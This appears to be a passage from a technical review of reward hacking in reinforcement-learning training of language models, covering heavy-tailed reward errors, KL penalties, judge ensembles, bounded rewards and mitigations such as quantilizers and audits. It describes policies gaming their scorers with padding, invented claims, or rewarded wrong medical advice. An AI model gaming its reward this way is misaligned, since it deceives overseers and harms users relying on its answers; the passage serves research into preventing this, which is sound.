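The KL penalty is the standard way to restrict optimisation, but it can fail if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If heavy-tailed errors cause those rewards, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting model.

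The trick is to be extreme very rarely. Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward above 1,000 through some fault in the scorer. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, and its KL distance is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.08$$

Best-of-16 moves more than 20 times as far. If rewards above 100,000 occur once in ten billion answers, producing such rewards 0.01% of the time gains the same 10 points with a distance of about 0.001. This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, producing rewards above 1,000 1% of the time would require a distance of nearly 10.

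Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, where weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They also tested two open reward models, whose rewards looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL distance of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

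So the catastrophic case is probably not the usual failure in practice. The assumption that the reward's errors are independent of answer quality seems to matter more. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with high errors tend to be bad. That is plausible for long answers, because the padding or invented claims that earn undeserved reward also make the answer worse.

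### Errors at the top of the ranking

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why scoring mistakes at the top of the ranking do far more damage in training than mistakes at the bottom. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 is boosted about 3,000 times as much as one that scores 0.1. An error at the bottom of the ranking therefore hardly affects what the policy writes.

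Their formula lets us compare scorers exactly. We measure an answer's true quality by its percentile among the starting model's answers. Of the three scorers, one ranks all answers correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half. The table gives the average percentile of answers from the policy trained with each scorer.

| Scorer | Weak optimisation (KL 0.04) | Moderate (KL 1.30) | Strong (KL 2.91) |
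|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 58 | 90 | 98 |
| Worse half reversed | 57 | 90 | 98 |
| Better half reversed | 56 | 60 | 52 |

The two faulty scorers misrank the same number of pairs. But one works as well as a perfect scorer under strong optimisation, while the other produces the familiar pattern in which the true quality of answers rises and then falls.

The formula assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover INVENTIVE, a poor answer with a perfect rubric score. The exponential weighting still applies in that case. The result depends on whether the answers with the highest scores deserve them, wherever those answers would fall in a correct ranking.

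Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote each rubric from the question alone, then refined it by finding what separated two strong answers. Before refinement, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. Four rounds of refinement on a varied set of strong answers raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9%.

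An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the refined medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the original rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged the comparisons. The researchers chose this setup to rule out a mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's, but it makes HealthBench the better evidence. In longer runs on medicine and finance, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, and refinement delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

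### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the KL penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and later experiments on long answers had mixed results. A stronger penalty kept Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy from collapsing into short answers, but none of the penalties Liu, Yu and colleagues tried kept policies from hacking judges that gave scores without reasoning.

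Weakening the penalty can greatly increase the loss from using a proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this loss grows exponentially with the size of the reward error divided by the penalty coefficient. If a scorer overrates an answer by 0.5, the ideal policy boosts that answer by an extra factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150, when the coefficient is 0.1. When the coefficient is 0.05, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

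A KL penalty can't catch a fault the starting model already has. Suppose the model tells patients the wrong fasting time in 30% of its answers, and the scorer gives those answers the highest scores. A policy can give the wrong time in every answer with a KL divergence from the starting model of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. With a coefficient of 0.003, the penalty reduces the reward by less than 0.004.

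Early stopping limits the distance more directly. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained without rubric dropout fell 17 points on ResearchQA after its peak, and stopping at the peak would have avoided that drop.

To find when quality peaks, a developer needs a measure of it other than the reward. Stopping training at that point also can't undo harm that began earlier. If answers gain coverage but lose accuracy from the first step, an average of the two may still be rising when the answers have become dangerous to rely on.

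### Several judges instead of one

If different judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. How much depends on how far the errors overlap. For $J$ judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the panel's worth as a number of independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

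In their tests, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between judges, at which even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

The measured benefit was correspondingly small. Using five judges instead of one to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The model writing the answers was tiny and solved only 3% of the problems, so these figures can't predict the benefit for long answers from a strong model, though the problem of shared errors applies more generally.

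Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but all members still shared some faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same result in reinforcement learning. Using several evaluators smoothed the reward curve, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on mathematics fell.

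Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among judges can't show that a score is safe. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and they had rated it correctly. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

### Bounded rewards

A reward with a maximum rules out the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe. If rewards range from 0 to 1, moving 1% of answers to the maximum raises the average by at most 0.01. Rubric scores and judges' marks usually have a maximum already.

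GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect within a group. If one of 16 rollouts scores higher than the others and the rest tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, whether the gap is 10 points or 10 million. That rollout is still reinforced more than any other in the group, so the bound slows the learning of an exploit but doesn't discourage it.

Ordinary reward hacking can still happen when the reward is bounded, as when policies got worse while earning the top mark of 9 from judges that didn't reason. A bound can even do harm, because the scorer can't separate good answers from excellent ones once both reach the maximum, and *Chasing the Tail* finds those distinctions the most important. Kwa and colleagues add that some true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with a trading system that needs to account for huge losses. A medical answer with a one-in-a-million chance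 of killing someone is arguably another example.

### Outside evaluators and human readers

A model from another company, kept out of training, can expose faults that the training scorer rewards, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did with undeserved rubric credit. This method is less dependable when the answers have no checkable result. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from two held-out evaluators, from different model families, had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer could have concluded that training had helped or hurt, depending on which evaluator they used.

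Long answers are even harder to score accurately. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long texts and found them inadequate. In one test, their ability to detect an error varied with its position in the answer and with the answer's length. An outside evaluator will also miss faults that models in general tend to score highly. GPT-4.1, for example, gave high ratings to adversarial outputs.

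People notice different things than GPT-4 does. They rated the bloated answers in the PrefBERT experiments 1.4 points lower than GPT-4 did, and reading a few dozen of those answers would have been enough to see the problem.

Reading a sample of answers can easily miss rare faults. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous error, a reader who examines 100 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 10%, and a 95% chance requires reading about 3,000 answers. These figures assume the reader recognises the error, but people without the evidence often don't. Checking a modest sample against documents is probably more useful than reading a large one for a general impression.

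### Changing the set-up instead of patching it

Under all of these measures, the policy still searches for the highest score, and the developer still repairs the scorer after noticing an exploit. There is a case for changing this arrangement. Each repair covers an exploit that somebody has already found, while more computing power lets the policy search more widely for the next one. The underlying problem is that nobody can list in advance every way a long answer might be bad, and a stronger optimiser doesn't provide that information.

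Some questions can't be answered as asked, like the one in *RubricBench* that left out the interest rate. The developer could let the policy appeal such questions instead of answering them. The appeal would name the missing item and give a probability that a checker will uphold it. A Brier score on that probability would penalise frivolous appeals. The developer would also need to include some questions known to be unanswerable, so that the policy is penalised if it never appeals.

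The scorer can also learn, if every confirmed exploit is added to an archive that it can consult. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate how much updating the scorer helps. If a developer collects fresh human feedback and retrains the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance, true quality ends higher by $\beta d \ln k$, in the notation of their curves. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions that they didn't test, and retraining helps only with the later decline, not with the share of the early gain that was never real.

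The policy could also report its own shortcuts after each answer, with the report rewarded separately from the answer. Random, expensive audits would catch some of what both the scorer and the report missed. The design is speculative and depends on a final checker that can be wrong. Its cost would be hard to justify for every rollout, but audits and appeals need only cover a small share of rollouts.

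The most radical option is to stop maximising the score. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which pick at random from, for example, the top-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, so a kind of bad answer that made up 0.1% of the original output can't exceed 1%, however badly the scorer overrates it. With best-of-16, the limit is 1.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last. A tenfold limit only helps if the starting model rarely makes the mistake in question. If 30% of its answers already give the wrong fasting time, every answer the quantilizer picks could still be wrong.
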